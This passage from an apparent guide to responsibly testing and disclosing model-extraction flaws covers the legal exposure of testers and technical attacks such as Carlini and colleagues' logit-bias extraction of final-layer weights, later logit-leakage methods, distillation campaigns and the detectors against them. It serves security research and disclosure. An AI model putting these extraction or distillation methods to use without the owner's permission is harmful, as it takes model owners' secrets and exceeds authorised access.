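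In the 2024 round, researchers asked for a further exemption for studying bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported the idea, but the Librarian refused on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register's main reason was that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't change. The decision suggests that section 1201 restricts less AI research than testers had feared, but it also leaves companies free to forbid the research in their terms and close accounts.

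### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The weights of a commercial model would normally qualify. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can sue someone who acquires a secret by "improper means". The Act's examples include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and it explicitly excludes reverse engineering.

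This appears to protect the tester completely, because parameter extraction is reverse engineering. But the owner can argue that reverse engineering becomes improper once the tester has agreed by contract not to do it. The tester can reply that the Act refers to a duty to maintain secrecy, which is different from a promise not to analyse a product. Justice Moreno of the California Supreme Court took roughly the tester's side in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003). He doubted that a company could use a standard consumer contract to change the statute's definition of improper means, but he wrote separately, so his opinion doesn't bind other courts. Whichever argument succeeds, the owner can still sue for breach of contract.

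The case closest to extraction concerned insurance prices. Compulife had a secret database of life-insurance rates and let the public request individual quotes from it online. Its competitors used a program to request more than 43 million quotes, which they then used on their own websites. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court said that taking enough quotes could amount to taking the secret database, even though each quote was public. It also said that using a program to collect more quotes than any person could collect might count as improper means. The trial court then found against the competitors on this point, and the appeals court agreed in 2024.

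A model's API is similar because each answer is available to any customer, but enough of them together can reveal the model. The competitors in *Compulife* wanted to run a business with the data, and an honest tester doesn't, but the case still gives testers a legal reason to keep a proof small. The contract forbids even the first query sent for extraction, but under *Compulife*'s reasoning the trade-secret claim gets stronger as the tester takes more.

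European law addresses the contractual ban more explicitly. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 lets people discover a secret by testing a product that is available to the public, or one that is lawfully in their possession if they have no "legally valid duty" to limit what they acquire. The directive's introduction adds that contracts can rule out reverse engineering, except where other laws limit such agreements. Nobody has settled whether a model that anyone can query but nobody can download counts as available to the public. If it doesn't, a valid ban in the terms of service could remove this defence entirely, whereas the American statute doesn't mention such bans. The difference matters because OpenAI and Anthropic both put business customers in the EU and the UK under Irish law.

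### Proposals for wider protection

The best-known proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024), asks AI companies for a legal commitment not to take action against good-faith safety research that follows disclosure rules, and a technical commitment to protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Because a company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker by the queries alone, the paper suggests letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

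The second commitment addresses the problem that an ordinary safe harbor does not. For extraction, it would also be harder to get than the first. A researcher who extracts a model may end up with a competing product rather than just a sample of harmful text, so a company could reasonably fear that rivals would apply for the same protection. Advance approval, with a cap on queries and a duty to delete the results, would meet much of that objection.

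*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes standard report forms and rules of engagement, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of AI flaws and include a safe harbor, and a shared system for passing reports to every company concerned. The shared system would be more useful for extraction flaws than for most others. If an interface leaks weights because it returns detailed probabilities, other companies' interfaces that return the same probabilities may have the same leak, and at present the tester has to find and persuade each company separately.

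Part of this now exists. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that organisations on its platform can adopt. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it builds on the Justice Department's policy and the company's existing safe harbor for conventional security research. The new statement covers tests of behaviour specific to AI systems, including "safety bypasses" and "robustness issues". HackerOne says it drew on recommendations including the second paper by Longpre and colleagues and the attempt to change section 1201.

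Each organisation chooses whether to adopt the statement, and those that do have a badge on their programme page. Unlike the older safe harbor, the AI version is not switched on by default for new programmes. Adopting it doesn't change a programme's scope, so a tester can't read it as permission to extract a model outside that scope. It also doesn't address account bans. HackerOne's examples don't include extraction, although its general definition of good-faith research is wide enough to cover a careful test.

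### A model on another company's cloud

Suppose a model owner's bounty program accepts reports of leaked weights, and its safe harbor covers research on models. A tester plans to send 500 queries to the model through an existing account with a cloud company that offers it. The finding would be in scope, but the queries would run on the cloud company's computers and under its terms.

A tester who uses a model through a cloud provider is still bound by the owner's restrictions but may not be protected by the owner's safe harbor. Anthropic applies its *Usage Policy* to people who reach Claude through cloud providers. For Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service, it has also used separate commercial terms with the same ban on training competing models. But Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which is older than its current bounty rules, excludes systems that a third party owns, operates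 or controls, "even where under an Anthropic domain", and refers researchers to that party's disclosure process.

| Who might act | On what grounds | Effect of the owner's safe harbor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model owner | Breach of its usage terms, or taking a trade secret | Protects the tester only if it covers tests through the cloud company |
| Cloud company | Breach of its own terms, or unauthorised access to its computers | None |
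| Federal prosecutor | Unauthorised access | Helps to show good faith, but the cloud company's permission matters more |
| Either company's automated detector | Suspicious traffic | None |

Even reporting a flaw can break a contract. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to disclose the output of some preview models to a third party unless Google agrees in writing. A tester who attached output from one of those models to a report for the model's owner would break those terms. Sending the report to Google first could break the owner's bounty rules, because OpenAI and Anthropic both ask testers to keep a flaw confidential until the company agrees to its release.

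The simplest solution is for the tester to open a separate account on the owner's own API, where the bounty clearly applies, and send the 500 queries there instead of through the cloud. If the weights leak, the owner can warn the cloud company.

Testing through the owner's API won't reveal the flaw if only the cloud version leaks, for instance because the cloud company returns probabilities and the owner's API doesn't. The flaw is then in the cloud company's interface, but the secret belongs to the model owner, so the tester needs written permission from both before sending anything. Each should also agree that the other may see the results. A tester who has already started should stop, keep a record of what was sent, and ask the owner whether its safe harbor covers those queries. The owner can't give permission on the cloud company's behalf, so the tester would be wise to talk to a lawyer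 before approaching that company.

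## Proving that weights leak without taking them all

A tester who has permission to query a model still has to decide how much to extract. A limited proof establishes the flaw while taking less than the flaw would allow. The best published example is Carlini and colleagues' attack on OpenAI's models in the winter of 2023–24. They showed that the interface leaked a whole layer of weights, but took only a single number from the most valuable models. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, so the attack no longer works in its original form, but the reasoning behind it still helps a tester decide how little to take.

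### Counting the dimensions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit, then converts these scores into probabilities. A logprob is the logarithm of one of these probabilities.

The logits come from the last layer. Everything before it turns the prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$. Here $h$ is the hidden dimension, the width of the model's internal vectors. The last layer is a matrix $W$ with $h$ weights for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary, and the logits are

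$$z = W \cdot g(p).$$

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden dimension $h$. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192. Their 32,000 logits can therefore vary in at most 8,192 independent ways, and an outsider who sees enough logit vectors can count those ways.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. Its secret weights are (1, 0) for the first token, (0, 1) for the second, (1, 1) for the third and (2, −1) for the fourth.

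| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits of the four tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| Second | (1, −1) | 1, −1, 0, 3 |
| Third | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |

An outsider who sees only the last column can check that the third list is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also give some mixture of the first two lists. Only two lists are independent, so the hidden dimension is 2.

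In general, the outsider puts the logits from $n$ prompts into a matrix $Q$ as its columns. Each column is $W$ times a hidden vector, so $Q = W \cdot H$, where $H$'s columns are those hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns, and a product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, so the rank of $Q$ is at most $h$. It equals $h$ if $W$ and $H$ both have rank $h$, as they nearly always do in practice once $n$ is larger than $h$.

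Real models round their numbers, and the rounding errors make every new column look slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and gives each one a size, its singular value. Rounding errors have much smaller singular values than real directions, so the attacker counts the values before the sharpest drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. Carlini and colleagues attributed the missing one to how the model normalises its hidden vectors. No drop appeared with fewer than 2,048 prompts.

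A tester who only wants the hidden dimension $h$ can ignore most of the layer. Logits for slightly more than $h$ tokens are enough, because a subset of that size almost always has the same rank as the logits for the whole vocabulary.

### Why the recovered layer differs from the original

The same logits also contain the layer itself. In the tiny model, the outsider can write the first two lists as the columns of a matrix $\tilde{W}$ and compare it with the true weights:

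$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = W \cdot \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The outsider has $W \cdot G$, where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. Here, its columns are the two secret hidden vectors.

More queries won't reveal $G$. If the owner replaced $W$ with $W \cdot S$ and altered the earlier layers to produce $S^{-1} g(p)$, the logits would stay the same, because $S$ and $S^{-1}$ cancel. So many final layers fit the outputs equally well, much as with the ReLU networks described earlier. Carlini and colleagues prove this for the common transformer designs. In designs with normalisation steps, only rotations and reflections leave the outputs unchanged, so an attacker could in principle narrow $G$ down to one of those. That would roughly halve the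 number of unknowns, but Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to do it.

This ambiguity leaves few unknowns relative to the size of the layer. OpenAI's model ada, a small version of GPT-3, has a hidden dimension of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its final layer holds about 51.5 million weights. $G$ accounts for only about 1 million unknowns, or 2% of the number of weights.

The attacker is still far from having a working model. In LLaMA 7B, the final layer has 131 million weights, about 2% of the total. The method can't recover the layer before it, because the steps between layers aren't linear and the rank argument fails there.

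### How the old interface revealed logits

OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens rather than their logits. It also let customers block words or make them more likely by setting a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the server added to the logits of chosen tokens. Each feature was harmless alone, but together they let anyone work out every token's logit.

The attacker first sends a prompt without any bias and notes the most likely token, $R$. Next, they send the same prompt with a large bias $B$ on four other tokens, which pushes those four into the top five alongside $R$. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the logprobs that come back for token $i$ and for $R$, then

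$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

For example, suppose $B$ is 20, token $i$ comes back with a logprob of −1.4 and $R$ with −13.4. The difference is 12, and subtracting the bias gives −8, so token $i$'s original logit was 8 below that of $R$. The attacker then moves on to the next four tokens. This reveals only the differences between logits, but they are enough to calculate the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

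Each query reveals four logits, so the cost is 0.25 queries per logit. For the whole layer, the attacker needs about $h$ prompts and all $l$ tokens:

$$\text{queries} \approx h \times l \times 0.25.$$

For ada this gives 1,024 × 50,257 × 0.25, or about 13 million queries, which is consistent with the fewer than 20 million that Carlini and colleagues report. For babbage, the next size up, the hidden dimension is 2,048 and the formula gives about 26 million queries, against a reported upper bound of 40 million. Finding only the hidden dimension takes roughly $h \times h \times 0.25$ queries, or about 262,000 for ada. The reported upper bound for that step is 2 million, so they may have collected more than the minimum.

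One of their published bounds looks like a misprint. They give 4 million queries for the final layer of a third model, babbage-002, although that layer has more weights than ada's.

A tester who agrees a limit with an owner should probably count logits instead of queries. Carlini and colleagues found that they could make the model repeat one token many times and read four new logits at each repetition. A single query can then reveal many times more logits than the formula implies, so a cap on queries alone would hardly restrict the extraction.

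### What they took and what they left

Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the interfaces of commercial language models. They built a proof of concept in November. In December they notified the affected services, along with several that this attack couldn't harm, in case a variant could. They don't say which model the proof of concept ran on, but they had OpenAI's approval before they extracted any layers from its models.

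The researchers tested the method on six models with public weights: two versions each of GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA. In five cases, the measured dimension was right or off by one. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of the designed 768. Because they had the weights, they could find the reason. At its usual precision, this model uses only 757 directions, and the other eleven are too small to register. On a closed model, the same result would have looked like a failure, because the owner would have said the number was wrong.

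They could also compare the recovered layers with the real ones, after calculating the $G$ that made the two fit best. The typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006. For a model with random weights it was 0.02, over 30 times the largest of those errors.

OpenAI gave them advance permission to attack five of its models. They say that they chose these five because no other production models could get it. Carlini and colleagues report these results:

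| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of measuring it | Did they extract the final layer? | Cost of the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Yes | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Yes | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | No | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | No | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | No | $8,000 (estimate) |

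OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 dimensions. For the two extracted layers, the researchers report errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 per weight compared with the true weights.

They left the other three layers alone "to preserve security of the weights". One sentence in the paper says both attacks worked on all five models, but the table of results contradicts it. Their blog post matches the table, describing the extraction of the layers of ada and babbage but only the size of GPT-3.5.

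The researchers had already shown on ada and babbage that the method recovered real weights through OpenAI's interface. If they had also extracted a GPT-3.5 layer, OpenAI would have learned little more about the flaw, and the researchers would have had part of a current commercial model on their computers. Ada and babbage were safer choices because they were older, and OpenAI has since retired them. Cost can't have been the main reason to stop, at least for babbage-002, whose layer would have cost about $12 to extract.

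Carlini and colleagues deleted all the data from the attack afterwards. They later found that the same logprobs also reveal which of two common normalisation methods a model uses, and they confirmed this on ada and babbage. They couldn't test it on GPT-3.5 because, as they explain in a footnote, they had already deleted those logprobs for security reasons. Deletion matters even after a limited proof, because data that a tester collects to calculate one number may contain other confidential information that nobody yet knows how to extract.

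Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, so an unknown tester can't expect the same welcome. We also can't tell from this case whether the hidden dimension alone would have persuaded OpenAI, which had the two complete layers as evidence too. But OpenAI fixed the interface even though nobody had extracted a layer of GPT-3.5. Not extracting it didn't hurt the researchers either, since their paper won a best paper award at the machine-learning conference ICML, according to TWIML's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*.

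### The fixes and later attacks

Google changed its interface after a 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers published their paper later that month. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same leak and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

Both companies limited the use of logit bias and logprobs in the same query. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer reported that the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned logprobs. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user noticed that the API now returned up to 20 logprobs instead of five. Customers could no longer push tokens of their choice into that list, which limited the value of the increase.

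The attack was still possible after the change, but it took more queries. An attacker can raise the bias on a token until the model just begins to choose it, and the bias needed is the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. The best version of this method that Carlini and colleagues tested took 3.7 queries per logit. At that rate, ada's layer would take about 190 million queries instead of 13 million. Removing logit bias altogether would have stopped all of their attacks, but developers have legitimate uses for it. Anthropic had never offered the setting, so its models weren't vulnerable to them.

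It is unclear how widely logit bias is still available, so a tester has to check the specific model. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as offering it together with the logprob of the most likely token. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that most commercial providers no longer let users bias logits. An OpenAI help page documents the setting with its old range of −100 to 100.

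Ellis and colleagues also found a way to estimate the hidden dimension without logit bias, from an interface that returns only the logprob of each generated token. Their attack, NightVision, sends short strings of unusual characters, after which the model gives many possible next tokens similar probabilities. After many repetitions, the same tokens have appeared in response to many different prompts, so the attacker can fill in a matrix like $Q$. On 32 open models, the average error was 23%, and the estimate was exactly right for four. The attack typically needed hundreds of billions of tokens per model, and reaching an error of 30% or less cost 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 method.

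Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, studied interfaces that accept a logit bias but return only the chosen token. Earlier methods could recover only the differences between logits. Chen and Gong recovered the actual values by exploiting the way computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. If a well-chosen bias lifts two logits past a point where the rounding gets coarser, which token is returned can depend on how large the logits originally were. An attacker who knows the logits' approximate range can recover two of them exactly in at most 52 queries, provided the server calculates them the same way each time. Chen and Gong used this to recover the whole final layer of a small public model, 512 × 64 weights, up to the usual unknown transformation. As a fix, they proposed subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding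 the bias.

They ran all of this on public models and servers they operated, so they exposed no company's secrets. But they didn't show that any commercial service leaks in this way.

### A ladder of proof

These studies suggest an order in which a tester can build up evidence, starting with tests that take nothing from the owner.

| Proof | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
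| A replica that the tester trains and serves | This design of interface leaks | Whether the owner's interface works the same way |
| An open model made by someone else | The method works on a realistic model, with a known error | Whether the owner's model leaks |
| One number from the live system | The live interface leaks an exact fact about the model | How accurately the weights themselves would come out |
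| Part of the weights, with permission | Real weights leak, to a known accuracy | Whether the method reaches the rest of the model |
| The complete model | An attacker can run a copy without the owner | Almost nothing about whether the flaw exists |

**A replica** is most convincing when it runs on the owner's service, as it did for Tramèr and colleagues, because the test then covers the real interface. Providers of large language models rarely let customers upload their own models, so a tester usually has to imitate the interface and can get important details wrong. For example, a replica of OpenAI's API that still applied the bias before calculating the logprobs would leak, but the real API stopped applying it in that order in March 2024.

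**An open model** gives the tester a correct answer to compare the result with. The comparison shows how large the error is and sometimes, as with GPT-2 Small, what causes it. If the tester runs the model on the server software the owner uses, the test may also expose a flaw in that software. Chen and Gong did this with three widely used server programs. But the owner may run a modified version or add noise that the tester's server doesn't have.

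The tester can show that the method works on the owner's model by measuring one number from the live system. The hidden dimension is a good choice because the owner knows the true value and can confirm it. It also supports a conclusion about the weights, since extending the same measurements to the rest of the vocabulary would give $W \cdot G$. The tester can estimate the price of the full extraction from the formula, as Carlini and colleagues did for GPT-3.5. The estimate assumes that the interface treats rare tokens like common ones and that nobody blocks the account before the extraction is finished.

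A correct number can also be a lucky guess. Ellis and colleagues round their estimates to multiples of 128, because the hidden dimensions of real models almost always follow such a pattern. There are only 64 multiples of 128 up to 8,192, and some, such as 4,096, are much more common than others. So the tester should send the singular values as well as the number. A sharp drop in them at exactly 4,096 is much better evidence than the number alone. For the same reason, an estimate that is off by 23% would prove little on its own.

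The tester can also check a prediction without the owner's help. In the tiny model above, suppose a fourth prompt gives logits of 5 and 1 for the first two tokens. The only combination of the first two lists that fits those values is three times the first plus twice the second, so the remaining logits must be 6 and 9. If the tester writes these down before querying them and they are correct, the tester has shown that the outputs follow the pattern. On a real model, the tester would read somewhat more than $h$ logits for a new prompt, predict a few others and then check them.

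This check would also help if the owner had disguised the model's size. As a defence, Carlini and colleagues added fake dimensions to the final layer of GPT-2 Small, which made it appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. A tester who reported 1,024 would have the wrong number but would still be right that the interface reveals logits.

How much the tester learns about the weights, beyond $h$ itself, depends on how many tokens they measure. If they measure exactly $h$ tokens, the result reveals essentially nothing about those tokens' weights, because for any other set of independent rows, some $G$ would turn the result into that set. Each token beyond the first $h$ reveals some information about the weights. Since the tester doesn't know $h$ in advance, the careful approach is to add tokens in small batches and stop soon after the count of large singular values stops rising.

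A tester needs the owner's explicit permission to take part of the weights, and the part has to be large enough to prove something. For ada, the weights for 1,024 tokens would be useless as evidence, because a suitable $G$ would fit them to any weights. With 1,124 tokens, about 2% of the vocabulary, the owner could test whether the recovered weights fit the real ones better than chance allows. By the formula, this would take about 290,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues took the weights for all 50,257 tokens, with OpenAI's agreement, and so could report the cost and accuracy for the full layer. A tester who only needs to show that weights leak could ask for permission to take much less.

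The owner also has to do more work at this stage, because $\tilde{W}$ can only be checked against the true weights. Someone at the company has to run the comparison or share the weights. A tester should settle who will run the comparison before extracting anything, because without it the tester would be holding confidential data without having proved much.

A tester can extract a complete model only if it is simple, like the logistic regressions and decision trees described earlier. Carlini and colleagues could extract at most one full layer. If an owner accepts the tester's finding of the hidden dimension but doubts that the layer can be extracted too, the tester can give the owner the code. The owner can then run the full extraction against its own model and compare the result with its actual weights.

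## Proving that behaviour can be copied

To prove that a model's behaviour can be copied, a tester has to show that a second model became more like the target by training on the target's answers, and how many answers that took. The owner can't confirm this by looking up a value, as they could with a hidden dimension, because the copy contains none of the target's weights.

### Training on the answers

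Zhao and colleagues express the training step as a formula. If the attacker sends the prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the target $M$ answers $M(x_i)$, training on these pairs adjusts the copy $M'$, known as the student, to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(M'(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big).$$

$L$ measures how far the student's output is from the target's answer. For text, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to each token the target wrote. If the target's answer begins with "Yes" and the student gives that word a probability of 20%, the loss is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61. If training raises the probability to 80%, the loss falls to 0.22. The student is normally an open model that can already read and write, so it only has to learn from the pairs how the target handles a task.

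The attacker needs only the text of the model's answers, because any answer good enough for a paying customer can also be used to train a copy. The owner can limit who gets answers and how many, but those limits don't cover conversations that other people have already had with the model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from data vendors. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes such purchases as the reason copying is hard to stop entirely.

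A student model trained to copy another model's behaviour has its own weights, so it does not qualify under bounty rules that require the original's exact or complete weights, as Google's have done. A rule that accepted copies would need a threshold for how close a copy must be, and there is no obvious one.

### The campaigns of 2026

Companies have reported copying on a much larger scale than any tester would need. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. One of the companies, MiniMax, was responsible for over 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

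In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, as Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports. By September, Anthropic had much higher counts:

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
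| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up transcripts it had already collected, and Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers the replies. The counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. China's government has rejected the accusations.

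Google and OpenAI describe similar activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports one campaign of over 100,000 prompts, which apparently aimed to reproduce the reasoning of Google's Gemini models in languages other than English. In a February letter to a US House of Representatives committee, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide the source of their requests, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security quotes OpenAI as saying in the same letter that the employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically.

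A useful copy takes far fewer queries than these campaigns used. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, to copy OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With no defence in place, the copy agreed with GPT-4.1 on 62.3% of questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after 500 queries and on 68.5% after 1,000.

Some of that agreement does not come from copying, because Llama could already answer many medical questions before it was trained on GPT-4.1's output. Dai and Dong therefore define the attacker's gain as the student's score after the queries minus its score before them. Agreement also depends heavily on the task. With the same 500 queries, it was only 28.4% on FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports.

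### Why a tester looks like a thief

Anthropic's example of the prompts it saw in these campaigns is one that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any business customer might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic looks for heavy use of a few valuable skills, repetitive prompts, and accounts that share payment methods or timing. A careful tester shows the first two signs because the test requires sending thousands of similar prompts about one narrow task.

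The batch detector by Liu and colleagues would probably flag the tester too. It turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and in their tests it caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the queries came from an attacker. A tester who sends 500 queries in quick succession could fill a third of a 1,500-query batch. Sending 4,000 queries from one account would be about six times the average per account in Anthropic's February figures.

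Dai and Dong's detector scores each query on its length, its use of words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has lasted. It flagged the attacker by about the fifth query and flagged none of 8,242 ordinary queries. But some heavy legitimate users came close to being flagged, with 5% of their queries scoring around 0.57 or more against a threshold of 0.6.

Unlike a ban, a defence that changes the model's answers can ruin the measurement without the tester noticing. Dai and Dong's system adds hints about obsolete topics, such as abandoned medical theories, to its answers so that an automated attacker wastes queries on them. This cut agreement after 1,000 queries from 68.5% to 57.2%. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google's defences can also make student models worse. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in June that its interventions against distillation on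 the model Fable 5 are visible to the user, but that its safeguards against developing competing models are not.

The tester should tell the provider in advance which account will send the queries, when, how many, and what they will look like. The tester should also ask whether the defences will stay on and, after the test, whether they changed any answers. A test with the defences on measures what an attacker would get from one account, while a test with them off measures how much can be learned from the answers themselves. Either result is useful, as long as the tester reports whether the defences were on.

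This notice has to go through the provider's reporting channel. Writing "I'm a security researcher" in a prompt is worthless, because Google caught the China-based hacking group APT31 making the same claim to Gemini. Google also counts researchers among the people it caught extracting its models. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for security research because fraudsters had been using them to gain access.

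A single account is easier to explain than several, and it may also give cleaner data. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that works only against people who pool answers from many accounts. A language model picks its words partly by chance, and the defence gives accounts that ask similar questions the same random draws. Their answers then tend to repeat each other, while each account on its own still gets normal answers. In the simplest version, $K$ accounts that each send $T$ queries collect only $T$ different answers between them. The error bound for a model trained on those answers then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$, so for someone with 50 accounts it is about seven times larger than it would be without the defence.

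A test run from one account can't show whether the provider would notice the same queries if an attacker spread them over hundreds of accounts. Using a separate account may not protect the tester's employer, because Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts and act against all those accounts together.

### A limited proof

Suppose a tester wants to show that a company's language model can be copied for one task, sorting product reviews into five types of complaint. The company has agreed in writing to a test from one account, although its terms ban training other models on its model's output. The tester has 5,000 public reviews that people have sorted, and sets 1,000 of them aside for testing. The tester must not use those 1,000 to train the student model or choose settings, or the result will look better than it is.

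The tester has a budget of 5,200 queries and uses 4,000 of them to train the student, a small open model that the tester will never release or deploy. Another 1,000 queries get the target's answers on the test reviews. The last 200 repeat some of those reviews to measure how often the target gives different answers to the same review, since no student can match an inconsistent target perfectly. Before training, the student gives a different answer from the target on 46% of the test reviews.

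| Training queries | Disagreement with the target |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 32% |
| 2,000 | 25.6% |
| 4,000 | 20.5% |

Part of this improvement would happen without copying. A student that learns to sort reviews from any good source will agree more often with a target that is good at sorting reviews. The tester therefore trains a second student, identical at the start, on the same 4,000 reviews with the labels that people gave them. This student disagrees with the target on 29% of the test reviews. The best estimate of what the target's answers added is the difference between the two students' disagreement rates, 8.5 percentage points, rather than the whole fall from 46%.

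The target's mistakes are even better evidence. Suppose the target and the human labels differ on 120 of the test reviews. The first student gives the target's label on 66 of these, and the second on 24. It is hard to explain that gap unless the first student copied the target's behaviour.

Each doubling of the queries cut disagreement by a fifth. If that continues, disagreement after $n$ queries is

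$$D(n) = 40\% \times 0.8^{\log_2(n/500)}.$$

Getting from 20.5% to 10% takes about 3.2 more doublings, and $4{,}000 \times 2^{3.2}$ is about 37,000 queries. The tester stops at 4,000 queries and reports 37,000 as a forecast.

The forecast's main weakness is that the curve may flatten, and four measurements are too few to rule this out. Suppose the student is too small ever to get below 12% disagreement, and each doubling removes two-sevenths of the disagreement above that level. Disagreement would then be 40%, 32%, 26.3% and 22.2%. The last two figures differ from the measured ones by less than two points, while the sampling error on 1,000 test reviews is about two and a half points either way. This curve therefore fits the data acceptably, yet it never reaches 10%. The tester would also need more queries if the decline were slower. If each doubling cut disagreement by only a sixth, as in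 Dai and Dong's experiment, the number needed would be about 64,000.

The tester can check the forecast without taking more from the company by repeating the experiment on an open model whose licence allows it. The tester can send that model 64,000 queries and see whether a forecast made at 4,000 would have been right. The company's model may still behave differently, but this test is much better than extending a line on a graph. It is also sensible to run it first, so that bugs in the training code don't waste queries to the company's model.

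The tester still ends up with a student that agrees with the target on almost 80% of reviews. The loss to the target's owner is small because the task is narrow, and a review sorter is of little use to someone who wants to copy the target's ability to program or reason.

### A vulnerability or a cost of selling access?

One argument for calling this a cost of doing business is that the interface is working as its owner designed it. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that extraction attacks don't threaten the "confidentiality, availability, or integrity of AI services", and that the risk falls on the developers. No patch would stop another model from learning from the answers. Stricter controls also turn away customers, a trade-off that Toner (2026) described to the US Senate's judiciary committee for misuse of AI in general. And an owner who has read any of the reports above learns little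 from another demonstration that a student model can learn from answers.

However, the loss from copying can be serious, and owners can limit it. Anthropic argues that the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with dangerous requests don't carry over to a copy. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences cut the data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. The defences wrongly flag less than 0.1% of traffic, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, but they also meant turning away significant revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. They mainly protect Claude's hidden reasoning and do less to protect ordinary answers, which are what the review sorter learned from.

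The cost argument holds against a report that proves only that a student model can learn from another model's answers, and such a report will probably be rejected. The argument is weaker once the owner has put a specific control in place, because a control can fail. Suppose a provider says that it blocks any account after 2,000 near-identical prompts, and a declared tester gets 4,000 answers with that control on. This is an ordinary security flaw with an ordinary fix, and the tester can prove it with a log of the queries, without training a student model.

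## Rating severity from the interface alone

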